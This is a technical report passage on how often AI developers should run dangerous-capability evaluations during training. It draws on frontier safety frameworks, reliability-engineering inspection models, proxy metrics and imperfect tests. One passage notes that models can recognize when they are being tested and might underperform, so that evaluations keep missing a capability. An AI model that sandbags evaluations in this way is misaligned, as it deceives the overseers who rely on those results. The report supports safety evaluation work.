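In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published rules that set the evaluation interval in effective compute. The condition on the interval still applies, but the quantities multiply instead of adding. If the developer evaluates at every k-fold increase in compute, and the warning level is a factor of B below the dangerous level, in the worst case the developer has a B/k-fold increase in compute left in which to respond.

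Version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every 6x increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. It promised warning tests that Google was confident a model would pass before coming within 6x, or three months of fine-tuning, of a critical level. B and k are both 6, so B/k is 1. This guarantees one evaluation between the warning level and the critical level, but in the worst case the model reaches the critical level just as that evaluation is run, leaving no time to respond. An earlier warning would leave some time, but the framework did not require one.

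Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy required an evaluation after every 4x increase in effective compute, including during training, and another every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The company aimed for a safety buffer of 6x in effective compute so that training could continue safely during the evaluations. If a model crossed the warning level just after one evaluation, its effective compute could grow 4x before the next, which would leave a factor of 1.5 of the buffer.

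Under the policy, if a model triggered the warning before the required safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and analyze the risk. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. If the test proved too cautious, with a buffer of more than 6x, Anthropic would write new tests before continuing. That provision limits unnecessary pauses, but it could also remove some of the extra time. The policy suggested that higher risk levels might require evaluations at every 2x increase or a larger buffer.

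OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for evaluations as often as necessary to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. It rated each risk as low, medium, high or critical, so a "high" rating could act as a warning for "critical", but it set no buffer as a multiple of compute. It also relied on forecasts. In one example scenario, OpenAI halts a run because staff predict that cybersecurity risk will become critical within six months. The time this leaves to respond depends on the quality of the forecast and on the unknown distance between "high" and "critical".

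### From multiples to days

Suppose the illustrative 100-day run uses ten times as much compute as the last model the developer evaluated, with no improvement in algorithms. It matches that model's compute on day 10 and reaches four times that amount on day 40. A 4x rule therefore gives one mid-run evaluation, on day 40, because the run ends before the next fourfold increase, to 16x.

The most dangerous case is when the previous model fell just short of the warning level. The new model then passes that level just after day 10, and with a 6x buffer it crosses the threshold on day 60. The table applies each developer's rule to this case. It omits the three-month rules, which would add at most one evaluation, around day 91.

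| Rule | Mid-run evaluations | Stated buffer | Time left after the first evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 6x | day 60 | at least 6x | none if the buffer is exactly 6x |
| Anthropic, 4x | day 40 | 6x | 20 days |
| OpenAI, 2x | days 20, 40 and 80 | none | unknown (40 days if the buffer were 6x) |

Twenty days is enough for an expert assessment and a decision to pause, though not for an eight-week laboratory trial. But it depends on the size of the run. If T is the length of the run in days and M is its compute relative to the last evaluated model, the time left is

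(B − k) · T/M

If better algorithms made each unit of compute twice as effective, M would rise from 10 to 20 and the 20 days would fall to 10. In a run 100 times larger than the last evaluated model, the evaluation would come on day 4 and the crossing on day 6. A fixed multiple therefore gives the developer the least time to respond when the developer makes its largest jump in scale, which is when it knows least about what the model will be able to do.

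A developer could correct for this by deciding how many days it needs before choosing the multiple. It could also allow for missed warnings. To fit three evaluations into a 6x buffer and still leave a factor of 1.5, it would have to test at every 1.59x increase (the cube root of 6/1.5). In the tenfold run, that means evaluations on days 16, 25, 40 and 63 and at the end. At $0.5 million each, they would cost $2.5 million, compared with $7.5 million for 15 evenly spaced evaluations. The saving comes from assuming that the warning window is dozens of days long.

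Effective compute can also be a poor guide to capability. Anthropic's policy suggested tracking it through measures such as the model's error in predicting text, which may not fall when a model learns to use tools. Anthropic and Google both added a three-month rule for this reason. The problem has grown since then. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A rule based only on compute multiples might not trigger an evaluation after such an improvement.

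Testing mid-run checkpoints that have not been fine-tuned can also use up part of the buffer unnoticed. Anthropic acknowledged that the performance of these checkpoints may not rise in step with compute, so the checkpoint from day 40 could fall short of a warning level that a finished model with the same compute would pass. Anthropic committed to fine-tuning mid-training models before evaluating them, which reduces this problem.

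### What a warning level assumes

All of these rules assume that a model will show a weaker, detectable precursor ability well before it becomes dangerous. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that developers should have to state and defend this assumption.

They divide the assumption into several parts. The precursor must be necessary for the dangerous capability, or a model could become dangerous without ever showing the precursor. The tests must measure the precursor well, and evaluators must elicit it fully. The gap in compute must be large enough, and the evaluations frequent enough, for someone to catch the precursor in time. This last requirement is the condition τ ≤ h − r.

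Barnett and Thiergart accept that some skills predictably come before others. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden backdoor. But they say that nobody can yet rigorously justify the claim that a dangerous capability must have precursors, or predict how large the gap between the two will be. A precursor and a dangerous capability might appear together because both depend on the same underlying skill.

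Liu and colleagues found that skills appear in a regular order during pretraining, which provides some support for the first claim. But this does not show how long a developer will have to act, and the tasks they studied were much simpler than a cyberattack.

Maintenance practice has similar requirements. Reliabilityweb lists four conditions for relying on early signs of failure: a clear sign, a reasonably consistent P-F interval, a practical way to inspect more often than that interval, and enough time left to act. An AI developer can usually meet the first by setting a warning score in advance and the third by automating its tests, but it has little evidence of how consistent or long the interval is. The 6x figures in the early policies were design targets for the tests, and Google's framework did not explain how the company would check that it had met its target.

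Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require a published list of assumptions, with justifications that outside experts review. For high-risk systems, they want development to stop unless the assumptions hold with very high probability. They still consider evaluations worth running when nobody can justify the assumptions, but not as proof of safety. Halting development is controversial because, by their own account, the requirement would rule out safety arguments based on precursors for now. Disclosure is easier to accept. If a developer publishes its values of h and r and its reasons for them, outsiders can check whether its interval is short enough.

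### When the gain is abrupt

An abrupt gain shortens the warning window and can eliminate it. SaferAI's *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* supports the 2x rule for this reason. It cites evidence that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a 5x increase in compute. It argues that the level of risk could therefore conceivably change over an increase of 3x or less, which would make a 4x rule potentially unsafe.

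A gain that happens over a 3x increase can fit entirely between two evaluations under a 4x rule, but a 2x rule would place at least one evaluation within it. If a dangerous skill goes from absent to complete within 5x, a warning level based on partial success at that skill cannot give 6x of warning, so the warning has to come from a different skill that appears earlier.

Some skills appear far more suddenly. The jumps that Baherwani and colleagues found in small models took the equivalent of 17 hours or less. With a 17-hour window and a three-day response, h − r is negative, so no testing interval is short enough. The developer could pause after each evaluation until the result arrives, but 15 three-day pauses at $2 million a day would cost $90 million, and a model could still pass through the whole window between two evaluations.

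Without a usable warning, the crossing is again a hidden failure, and the compute rules become expensive. In the tenfold run, a 4x rule with a final evaluation gives tests on days 40 and 100. A crossing on day 41 would go undetected for 59 days and cost $590 million. With a 20% chance of a crossing and a constant hazard rate, this schedule has an expected cost of about $53 million, four times that of 15 evenly spaced evaluations.

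If the warning always comes in time, the same two tests cost $1 million and prevent the loss. On these illustrative numbers, the two-test schedule is cheaper only if fewer than about one crossing in eight comes without a usable warning. A developer who cannot be confident of that should keep testing for the dangerous capability itself at the interval given by the square-root rule, even while the warning tests find nothing.

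## Using measurements during training to choose the next test

Before training starts, a developer could write down every schedule calculated so far, because those schedules use only a yes or no from each test. Most evaluations also produce a score, and a model that scores 55 when the dangerous level is 60 needs another test sooner than one that scores 20. In condition-based inspection, engineers use the result of each inspection to decide when to do the next one.

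### Measuring wear instead of waiting for failure

A tire's tread gets thinner with use, and the tire is unsafe once the tread falls below a certain depth. Clark, Min and colleagues (2025), in *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models*, call this a soft failure. If D(t) is the amount of wear at time t and D₀ is the failure threshold, the failure time is when D(t) first reaches D₀. In one of their examples, engineers tracked 15 lasers that needed increasing current to stay equally bright, and counted a laser as failed when its current had risen by 10%.

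Engineers who measure wear can estimate failure times from data with few or no failures. This suits AI developers, who have seen very few capability thresholds crossed but can score every checkpoint. However, as Clark and colleagues point out, these estimates depend heavily on where the threshold is, and a capability threshold is much harder to set than a minimum tread depth.

Wear is partly random, so engineers model it as a random process. A gamma process can only go up, which suits cracks and corrosion. A Wiener process drifts upwards on average but can also fall, which suits test scores better. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) found that benchmark scores often reverse from one checkpoint to the next, even late in training.

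A score is also only an indirect measure of the capability. *On competing risk and degradation processes* similarly models an observable marker separately from the deterioration, which nobody can observe. The calculations below treat the score and the capability as the same until the end of the section, which treats them separately.

### Shorter gaps near the threshold

The simplest condition-based schedules use a formula that turns the latest measurement into a waiting time. Castro and Landesa (2024), in *A dependent complex degrading system with non-periodic inspection times*, study a system with several growing defects, such as corrosion pits, and set the gap to

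max(Tᵣ, T · kⁿ · (1 − W/M))

T is the gap for a system without defects, n is the number of defects, and k is a number below 1 that shortens the gap for each defect. W is the size of the largest defect, and M is the size at which the engineer replaces the system. Tᵣ is the time needed to prepare an inspection, and it keeps the gap from shrinking to zero.

In the numerical example, the system fails when a defect reaches size 8, k is 0.95 and Tᵣ is 1. The cheapest policy found has T = 6.6 and M = 6.1. With a single defect, the gap would be 3.2 time units at size 3 and 1.2 at size 5.

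Yousefi and Coit (2019), in *Dynamic Inspection Planning for Systems with Individually Repairable Components*, instead recalculate the cheapest inspection interval after each inspection. Their system has three components and fails if any one of them does. The best interval is 3.3 time units when all three are new and 1.04 when each has 10 mm of wear. It is only 0.14 when one component is close to its limit, even if the other two are new. Similarly, a developer who tests for several dangerous capabilities has to schedule the next test based on the capability closest to its threshold, even if the others are far from theirs.

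### What adapting a schedule saves

Bismut and Straub (2021) tested adaptive planning on a model of a steel frame that supports an offshore wind turbine, in *Optimal Adaptive Inspection and Maintenance Planning for Deteriorating Structural Systems*. The frame has 22 welds that can crack and a planned life of 40 years. The best initial plan was to inspect nine welds every seven years. When the first inspection found no damage, they recalculated the plan and the interval rose to nine years. The expected cost of the remaining years fell from 16.9 to 15.9 times the cost of launching a round of inspections.

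That is a saving of only 6%. Bismut and Straub think it is small because their model had predicted a clean first inspection, and they expect a surprising result to change the plan more. An AI developer should likewise expect a low score that everybody predicted to hardly change the plan for the next test, and most of the benefit to come from the rare score that is much higher than forecast.

They also had to decide which nine welds to inspect. Ideally, an engineer would pick the welds with the highest value of information, which is the expected saving from better decisions once the result is known. This is too slow to calculate for a large structure, so they ranked the welds by combining how likely each was to have failed with how much its failure would weaken the frame. A developer that cannot run every test in every round could similarly rank its tests by the chance of a crossing and the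 harm that crossing would do.

Many industries do not adapt their inspection schedules. *Coating Breakdown Prediction for Ships and Inspection Planning* (Truong-Ba, Cholette and colleagues, 2026) reports that ship operators still inspect mostly at fixed times, because condition-based inspection would require measuring the coating all over the ship. AI developers can take measurements more easily, since software can run a short benchmark on every checkpoint.

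### A score that drifts towards a threshold

Suppose a cybersecurity test is scored from 0 to 100, and evaluators regard 60 as the dangerous level. During training the score rises by μ = 0.5 points a day on average. Its volatility is σ = 2 points per square-root day, which means that the change over t days has a standard deviation of 2√t points, or 2 points after one day and 4 after four. The developer wants at most a 5% chance that the score reaches 60 before the next test. (These numbers are illustrative, like those of the 100-day run.)

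If the score is now d points below the threshold and follows a Wiener process, the chance that it reaches the threshold within τ days is

P(τ) = Φ((μτ − d)/(σ√τ)) + e^(2μd/σ²) · Φ(−(μτ + d)/(σ√τ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Statisticians call this the first-passage formula. The first term is the chance that the score is above the threshold at the end of the gap. The second adds the cases in which it crosses the threshold and then falls back.

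At a score of 40, d is 20. After 13 days, the first term is 3.1% and the second is 1.8%. The total of 4.9% is just under the limit, so the developer can wait about 13 days before the next test. At a score of 50, the developer can wait at most 4.3 days.

Halving the distance to the threshold therefore cuts the time between tests to about a third. A rule that shortens this time in proportion to the distance would be too lenient here. If it set the next test 13 days after a score of 40, it would set it 6.5 days after a score of 50, and the chance of crossing the threshold by then is 15%. Castro and Landesa's rule is proportional in this way, but it has a safety margin because the engineer replaces the system well before it fails.

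Whether a brief crossing should count is debatable, but counting it is safer because a thief who copies the weights during one gets the capability. *Passage times of perturbed subordinators with application to reliability* (2012) instead dates the failure from the last time a fluctuating signal passes the threshold, which ignores temporary crossings. If the developer counted only crossings that were still in place at the next test, the gap at a score of 40 would rise from 13 days to about 15.

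The gap before the next test is more sensitive to the score's volatility than to its average growth. If the score rose twice as fast, the gap after a score of 40 would fall from 13 days to 9. If the volatility doubled instead, it would fall to 5. (A later section examines Google DeepMind's provision for testing more often when progress speeds up.) The choice of random process matters less. With a gamma process that has the same average growth and variance, the chance of a crossing is 5.7% in the 13 days after a score of 40, and 5.2% in the 4.3 days after a score of 50.

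The schedule also has to allow for measurement error. If each test uses 400 new questions, a score near 50 has a standard error of 2.5 points, so a model that scores 50 might really be at 53. Allowing for this error raises the estimated chance of a crossing within 4.3 days from 5% to nearly 9%. To bring it back to 5%, the developer would have to shorten the gap to 3.3 days.

Measurement error also makes the score look more volatile than it is. With a true volatility of 2, the measured score would change by about 4 points from one day to the next. A developer who treated all of that change as real would test every 5 days at a score of 40, when every 13 days would be enough. Comparing scores taken weeks apart helps separate real movement from measurement error, because only real movement accumulates. Averaging results from neighboring checkpoints reduces the error.

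The 5% limit is arbitrary, and the developer could schedule tests by comparing costs instead. If late detection costs $10 million a day, the most useful time for an extra test within the 13-day gap is around day 11. The test would have a 2.3% chance of finding a crossing two days early, so it would save about $470,000 on average, slightly less than its $500,000 cost. At a score of 50, an extra test within the 4.3-day gap would save less than $200,000. On cost alone, the developer could wait about 5.3 days at that score and accept a 9% chance of a crossing, because the next test would detect it soon after it happened.

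### Sudden jumps limit every gap

A Wiener process moves gradually, but some skills appear abruptly during training, as earlier sections described. Suppose that the model can also jump past the threshold from any score, and that such jumps arrive at a rate of 0.01 a day. The chance of at least one jump in τ days is 1 − e^(−0.01τ), which reaches 5% after 5.1 days. If the schedule allows at most a 5% chance of crossing the threshold between tests, the gap can't be longer than 5.1 days, however low the latest score is.

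| Current score | Longest gap, gradual change only | Longest gap with jumps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36 days | 5.1 days |
| 30 | 24 days | 5.1 days |
| 40 | 13 days | 5.1 days |
| 50 | 4.3 days | 3.3 days |
| 55 | 1.3 days | 1.2 days |

Every score from 20 to 40 leads to the same schedule, so a measurement in that range does not change when the developer tests. Measurements affect the schedule only in the last 20 points before the threshold.

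A rate of 0.01 a day is pessimistic, since it implies a 63% chance of a jump during a 100-day run. In general, the ceiling is roughly the accepted chance divided by the jump rate. The illustrative run's hazard rate of 0.0022 a day would give a ceiling of 23 days. But a developer needs evidence for a low rate, and little is available. The ten runs without a crossing in an earlier example rule out only rates above 0.0030 a day, which supports a ceiling of 17 days. Anyone who wants to wait a month because the score is low is relying on an assumption about jumps that can't be checked using the score.

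### Cheap tests first, full evaluations on a trigger

A developer can combine frequent tests with thorough ones in a two-stage procedure. Software runs quick measurements on every checkpoint, and a result past a set level triggers a full evaluation. The quick measurements could include the model's error in predicting text (its loss), short benchmarks, and easier versions of the dangerous task, such as a simulated attack on a network with fewer defenses.

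The developer can also use the first-passage formula to set the trigger. Suppose a quick test runs every day and a full evaluation takes three days. The full result could then arrive up to four days after the score passes the trigger, because the score may pass it just after a quick test. The trigger should therefore be a level from which the chance of reaching the threshold of 60 within four days is at most 5%. That level is about 50, or 49 after allowing for a standard error of 2.5 points. If the full evaluation shows that the model is still below the threshold, the developer uses its score to schedule the next full evaluation.

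Cheap tests can also allow longer gaps between full evaluations, if they detect the jumps in capability that limit those gaps. Suppose they detect nine jumps in ten. The jumps they miss occur at a rate of 0.001 a day, so the maximum gap rises from 5.1 days to 51. At $20,000 a round, daily cheap tests cost $2 million over the run. Two scheduled full evaluations add $1 million, and each extra one triggered by a cheap test adds $0.5 million. Without the cheap tests, the developer would need 20 full evaluations, costing $10 million.

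Most of this saving depends on the cheap test detecting nine in ten jumps. If it detected only half of them, the ceiling would be 10 days and the developer would need ten scheduled evaluations. The total, including the cheap tests, would be $7 million.

### How well cheap measurements predict capability

Loss is the easiest measurement to get, because the training software already records it, but it is a poor guide to difficult skills. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on ordinary web text and compared this with their ranking on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. The average rank correlation was 0.36.

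Patel and colleagues instead show the model a solution written by an expert or a stronger model, and measure how well it predicts each next fragment. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still get better at predicting the right steps, so this measurement can improve while the benchmark score is stuck at zero. It is also fast, because the model doesn't have to write anything. No single statistic worked well on every benchmark, but a combination of them achieved a correlation of 0.81 on benchmarks that they had not used to choose the combination.

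Their other test matters more for scheduling. It followed one model, OLMo-3-7B, through pretraining and used early checkpoints to forecast its benchmark accuracy at up to 18 times as much compute. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute alone. If a score rises 0.5 points a day, an error of 2.4 points makes the predicted date of crossing a threshold wrong by about 5 days, and an error of 5.9 points makes it wrong by about 12. An error of 5 days is small enough to decide which week to run a full evaluation. However, this is one pretraining run on ordinary benchmarks, and the method needs expert solutions to the task, which would be dangerous to keep if the task were making a biological weapon.

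Forecasts of this kind often fail. Patel and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found only a minority of the trends fitted to benchmark scores extended reliably to larger models.

A developer can also train a probe, a small predictor that estimates how a model would do on a benchmark. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) reports how well probes trained at one checkpoint work on later ones. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a probe trained at checkpoint 200 scored 0.93 there and 0.87 at checkpoint 1200. A new probe trained at checkpoint 1200 also scored 0.87, which suggests that the drop was not due to the old probe's age. On grade-school mathematics, the old probe scored 0.75 and the new one 0.74. On these benchmarks, a developer could keep using an old probe without losing much.

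Other researchers look for early signs inside the network. The most ambitious attempt is *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint on very small models. It studies copying, the ability to continue a sequence correctly when it reappears in the text. Before a model can do this, it develops an attention pattern in which each word attends to the previous one. Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random seeds, and raised an alarm for each when this pattern passed a fixed strength.

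The alarm came a median of 975 training steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of the training up to that point. Its timing had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the timing of the ability. A rule using loss had the same correlation but a median warning of only 50 steps. If a crossing on day 60 of the illustrative run had the same proportions, the internal alarm would come about nine days ahead, which is enough time for a three-day evaluation. The loss alarm would come about 11 hours ahead. Howe then tested the unchanged rule on new models. It predicted when the ability would appear to within 150 steps in all 10 runs with a wider network, and in 9 out of 10 runs with a different artificial language.

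The same preprint also reports false alarms. Howe designed another language in which looking back at the previous word is useful even without copying, and trained ten models that were unable to learn copying. The alarm went off in all ten. An alarm that also required early signs of copying in the model's output avoided this, but designing it took a detailed understanding of how copying works, and nobody understands in that detail how a model learns to carry out a cyberattack.

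In checkpoints of larger public models from the Pythia and OLMo families, the attention pattern also appeared before the ability. There was only one run of each kind, so it was not possible to test whether the pattern predicts differences between runs. One Pythia model lost much of its copying ability late in training, so a capability can fade after it appears.

Three other studies from 2026 report weaker or more limited results.

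- *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* found that measurements of a network's weights and gradients (the adjustments that training makes to the weights) improved forecasts of how a run would end in every task. Sometimes the improvement over loss and accuracy curves was small.
- *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* tracked how many independent directions a model's internal representations use. The measure showed whether a capability was coming, but not when it would arrive relative to others. Easy tasks gave no advance signal at all.
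- *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* found that information can be readable inside a model before it affects the model's answers. But being able to read the information does not prove that the model uses it.

Internal measurements are a reasonable addition to the first stage of testing, because a false alarm there leads only to one unnecessary full evaluation. The evidence for them is too weak for a developer to cancel a scheduled evaluation because they show no warning signs.

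### When the proxy stops tracking the capability

A quick test is useful only while its results still predict the dangerous capability. That relationship is especially likely to change when the developer changes the training method or the model gets new tools.

Howe shows that halving the learning rate, which controls how far each step adjusts the weights, made the time between the alarm and emergence 2.3 times as long. Halving the amount of data per step had a similar effect. A forecast of emergence 975 steps after the alarm would then have been much too early. A proportional rule worked better, because the alarm came after about 84% of the time to emergence across 80 runs with various settings.

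In separate experiments on delayed learning in small networks, some monitors stopped working when Howe changed the training method. The best monitor with few false alarms gave 10,400 steps of warning under the original method but none under the new one, because the change disrupted the signals that had suppressed false alarms. A simpler monitor kept working but was more prone to false alarms.

The switch from pretraining to reinforcement learning is a much bigger change. As noted earlier, loss may not reflect new skills with tools. Counting completed tasks can also fail: in the puzzle experiment by Sun and colleagues, success came in one late jump, so a cheap test that counted complete solutions would have given almost no warning. A cheap test can also give false alarms if the reinforcement learning tasks resemble it. Its score may then rise quickly while the dangerous capability hardly changes,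 and the developer pays for full evaluations that find nothing.

A new tool can change a model's capability without any training. Suppose the cheap test gives a score of 50, and the developer then connects the model to a program that searches software for security flaws. The model would score 58 with this program, but the cheap test still runs without it. The developer therefore believes the threshold is 10 points away and waits 4.3 days, expecting a 5% chance of a crossing. With the program, the threshold is only 2 points away and the chance is 78%.

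A developer can guard against this by running a full evaluation whenever a new tool or training method is introduced, whatever the model scores on the cheap test. After such a change, the old estimates of μ and σ no longer apply, and neither does the cheap-test score that used to correspond to the dangerous level. The developer should also run the cheap test with every tool the model can use.

Estimating them again takes several full evaluations, each paired with a cheap test on the same checkpoint. If the two disagree by more than their usual error, the developer should stop using the cheap test to postpone full evaluations. Until the developer has enough pairs, the square-root rule's fixed interval of 6.7 days is a better guide than the cheap test's score, though a high score should still bring the next evaluation forward.

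## Allowing for evaluations that miss, raise false alarms or cause harm

Most of the schedules so far assume that a full evaluation finds the capability whenever the model has it, never reports one that the model lacks, and does no damage. Real evaluations can fail in all three ways. Random misses are a reason to test more often, but repeating a test doesn't help if it can't detect the capability at all.

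### Random misses

Suppose each evaluation has a chance β of missing a capability that the model has, independently of the others. The first evaluation after a crossing comes τ/2 days later on average. Before one succeeds, an average of β/(1 − β) evaluations miss, and each miss adds a full interval. The mean delay is therefore

τ/2 + τβ/(1 − β) = τ(1 + β)/(2(1 − β))

Putting this delay into the cost per day and minimizing as before gives

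τ* = √(2c/(λv)) · √((1 − β)/(1 + β))

The table applies this to the illustrative run.

| Chance of a miss | Best interval | Mean delay in detection | Cost per day, compared with perfect tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.7 days | 3.3 days | the same |
| 10% | 6.1 days | 3.7 days | 11% higher |
| 30% | 4.9 days | 4.6 days | 36% higher |
| 50% | 3.9 days | 5.8 days | 73% higher |
| 90% | 1.5 days | 14.6 days | over four times as high |

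If a test misses half the time, the best interval between tests is 42% shorter than for a test that never misses. A developer who ignored the misses and kept testing every 6.7 days would raise the expected cost only about 15% above the minimum, because the cost changes slowly with the interval.

Improving the test helps more than adjusting the schedule. The lowest cost per day depends on c(1 + β)/(1 − β), so reducing β, the chance of a miss, from 50% to 10% is worthwhile even if each round costs 2.45 times as much. In the illustrative run, the developer should be willing to pay up to $1.2 million a round for the better test instead of $0.5 million.

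Spreading tests out is also better than running them in pairs. If β is 50%, running two tests together every 7.7 days gives a mean delay about 11% longer than running one every 3.9 days.

When the hazard rate changes during the run, Kaio and Osaki's *Inspection Policies* applies the same correction, multiplying Keller's density of checks by √((1 + β)/(1 − β)). *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* derives an exact solution for tests that take time and can miss a failure, with any failure distribution.

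### A longer wait before the first test

With a constant hazard rate, equally spaced inspections are slightly suboptimal if they can miss failures. Kaio and Osaki prove that when inspections can both miss failures and report false ones, the best schedule has a longer interval before the first inspection and equal, shorter intervals after that.

The engineer knows the unit works at the start. After the first inspection finds nothing, the unit may still have failed, because the inspection could have missed the failure. The next inspection is therefore worthwhile after a shorter wait than the first.

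In one of their examples, the hazard rate is 0.02 per unit of time, an inspection costs 10, downtime costs 4 per unit of time, and inspections miss 10% of failures but raise no false alarms. The best schedule has a first interval of 15.11 units of time and later intervals of 13.37.

When the chance of a crossing in each interval is small, their cost formula without false alarms gives later intervals that follow the square-root rule with the correction for misses, and a first interval 1/(1 − β) times as long. For the illustrative run with β = 50%, the first evaluation comes on day 7.7 and the rest follow every 3.9 days. By day 7.7 there is a 1.7% chance that the model has crossed. A negative result halves this to about 0.9%, and 3.9 more days of training bring it back to 1.7%.

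This calculation assumes that the untrained model lacks the capability, which is a safe assumption when training starts from scratch. If the run starts from an existing model, that model could already have a capability that earlier tests missed, so the developer should not wait longer for the first test.

The last evaluation also leaves a 0.9% chance of an undetected crossing. Three more tests of the final checkpoint would cost $1.5 million and reduce that chance to about 0.1%, if their misses are independent.

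### Misses that repeat

Misses in AI evaluation are often not independent. If evaluators use the same weak prompt on day 10 and day 20, the second test will probably miss whatever the first one missed. Repeated tests will probably also miss a capability that none of them cover.

Reliability engineers know this problem from safety equipment. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, divide hidden faults into those that a test can reveal and those that it can't. The share it can reveal is the coverage, κ. The second kind of fault stays hidden until an overhaul or an emergency. If tests take place every τ hours and overhauls every τ̃ hours, the average probability that the equipment is dead is

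κλτ/2 + (1 − κ)λτ̃/2

In one of their examples, the test can reveal 80% of faults, the failure rate is one per million hours, and the equipment is tested yearly and overhauled every ten years. By this formula, the equipment is not working about 1.2% of the time, and more than two thirds of that comes from the 20% of faults that the test can't reveal. Testing twice a year would reduce the figure only to 1.05%, while raising the coverage to 90% would reduce it to 0.83%.

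Now suppose that an AI developer's tests find every crossing of some kinds and never find the other kinds, which make up half of all crossings. The hazard rate that matters for scheduling is then λ/2, and the best interval is 9.5 days, compared with 3.9 days when misses are independent. A developer whose tests miss 50% of crossings should therefore test more often than the square-root rule suggests if the misses are independent, and less often if the tests always miss the same kinds.

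Negative results are also much weaker evidence when misses repeat. If there is a 20% chance of a crossing and half of crossings are undetectable, there is still an 11% chance that the model has the capability after every test in the run has come back negative. The undetectable crossings add an expected loss of roughly $50 million during the run, which extra tests cannot reduce.

Real evaluations probably fall in between. An earlier example required three chances to catch a warning, because three independent tests that each miss 30% of warnings will all miss the same warning only about 3% of the time. But suppose 20% of warnings can't be detected by any test, and each test independently misses 12.5% of the rest. Each test still misses 30% of warnings overall, but about 20% of warnings now get past all three.

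Evidence of repeated misses comes mainly from research on elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, describes Apollo Research's observation that models that fail without tools often succeed with better support from evaluators. It argues that a capability claim that doesn't specify the elicitation is only a claim about one test setup. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that benchmark results alone can't reliably predict real-world risk.

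A model that recognizes a test may also perform worse on it than it would elsewhere, and the evaluation could then miss the same capability at every checkpoint. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model in each company's family scored highest. The study measured only whether models can recognize tests when asked, so it doesn't show how often they underperform.

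Better tests are the remedy for all of these misses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists methods researchers have tried, such as testing versions of a model without its trained refusals, giving the model tools, and making small changes to its weights. But a list of methods does not show how much they cover. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer half marks on elicitation because its policy named prompting, fine-tuning and tools but did not explain why these would match an attacker's efforts.

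A developer can schedule a stronger evaluation separately, as engineers schedule overhauls. Suppose an intensive elicitation exercise costs $5 million and detects the half of crossings that the ordinary tests miss. The square-root rule, applied to that half, gives one exercise every 30 days. Whenever evaluators discover a better method during an exercise, they can add it to the ordinary tests.

### Tests for different levels of danger

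A developer also has to decide which levels of capability to build tests for. In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this choice. They place all dangerous capabilities on one scale, y, and order the tests by the level of danger each can detect. The AI system's true level at time t is yₜ, and it fails every test for a higher level.

The function r(y) describes how sensitive the tests are around level y. The evaluators' estimate, ŷ, is the highest level that any test detects. For ŷ to be no higher than y, all the tests between y and yₜ must miss, which has probability

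P(ŷ ≤ y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du)

where the integral runs from y to yₜ. If r is constant, the estimate falls short of the true level by about 1/r on average, once the model is well above zero. Bova, Di Stefano and Han call this shortfall the bias.

For a threshold y*, the chance of detecting a crossing is 1 minus the same expression, with the integral running from y* to yₜ. This chance is zero at the moment of crossing and rises as the model moves further past the threshold. The lag is the time until the estimate passes the threshold.

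Their illustration uses a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5 and a model that rises one level per time step. One set of tests is four times as sensitive as the other. The average lag is 0.5 steps with the sensitive tests and 1.5 steps with the weak ones, counting only detected crossings. The weak tests miss just under 10% of crossings.

They then suppose that evaluators lacked the resources to build good tests for levels above 6, so sensitivity drops sharply there. The chance of missing the crossing altogether rises to 40% for the weak tests but only to about 10% for the sensitive ones. The average lag for the weak tests falls to 1.27 steps, but only because it excludes crossings that the tests would have detected late and now miss. If the threshold is above the point where sensitivity drops, even the set with sensitive lower-level tests misses more than 80% of crossings.

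These numbers are illustrative, and Bova, Di Stefano and Han say that sensitivities are hard to infer from real evaluations. Their model also leaves out false alarms. Their assumption about repeated tests is more useful for scheduling. They assume that a test gives the same result each time unless somebody changes the test, so new information comes only from new tests or from tests for levels that the AI model has just reached. Under this assumption, which is an extreme version of the repeated misses described above, retesting more often can't remove the lag.

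Suppose the danger level in the illustrative run rises one step every ten days. The sensitive tests then detect a crossing ten days sooner than the weak ones, which saves $100 million per crossing, or about $20 million per run. Even testing continuously would save less than $7 million per run, because it would remove only the average wait of 3.3 days between a test becoming able to detect the crossing and the next evaluation.

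Bova, Di Stefano and Han recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current estimate of the model's level and tests for higher levels. A developer that concentrates its tests above the threshold learns little about how fast the model is approaching it, and tests near the current level soon become too easy. The paper also simulates competition between developers that reduces spending on new tests. In this simulation, the existing tests stay accurate for a while, and then the bias and lag grow quickly. A good detection record is therefore weak evidence about the next model unless the developer has kept building harder tests.

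### False alarms accumulate

An evaluation can also indicate a capability the model lacks. The scoring software may contain a bug, the answers may have leaked into the training data, or a model just below the threshold may score above it by chance.

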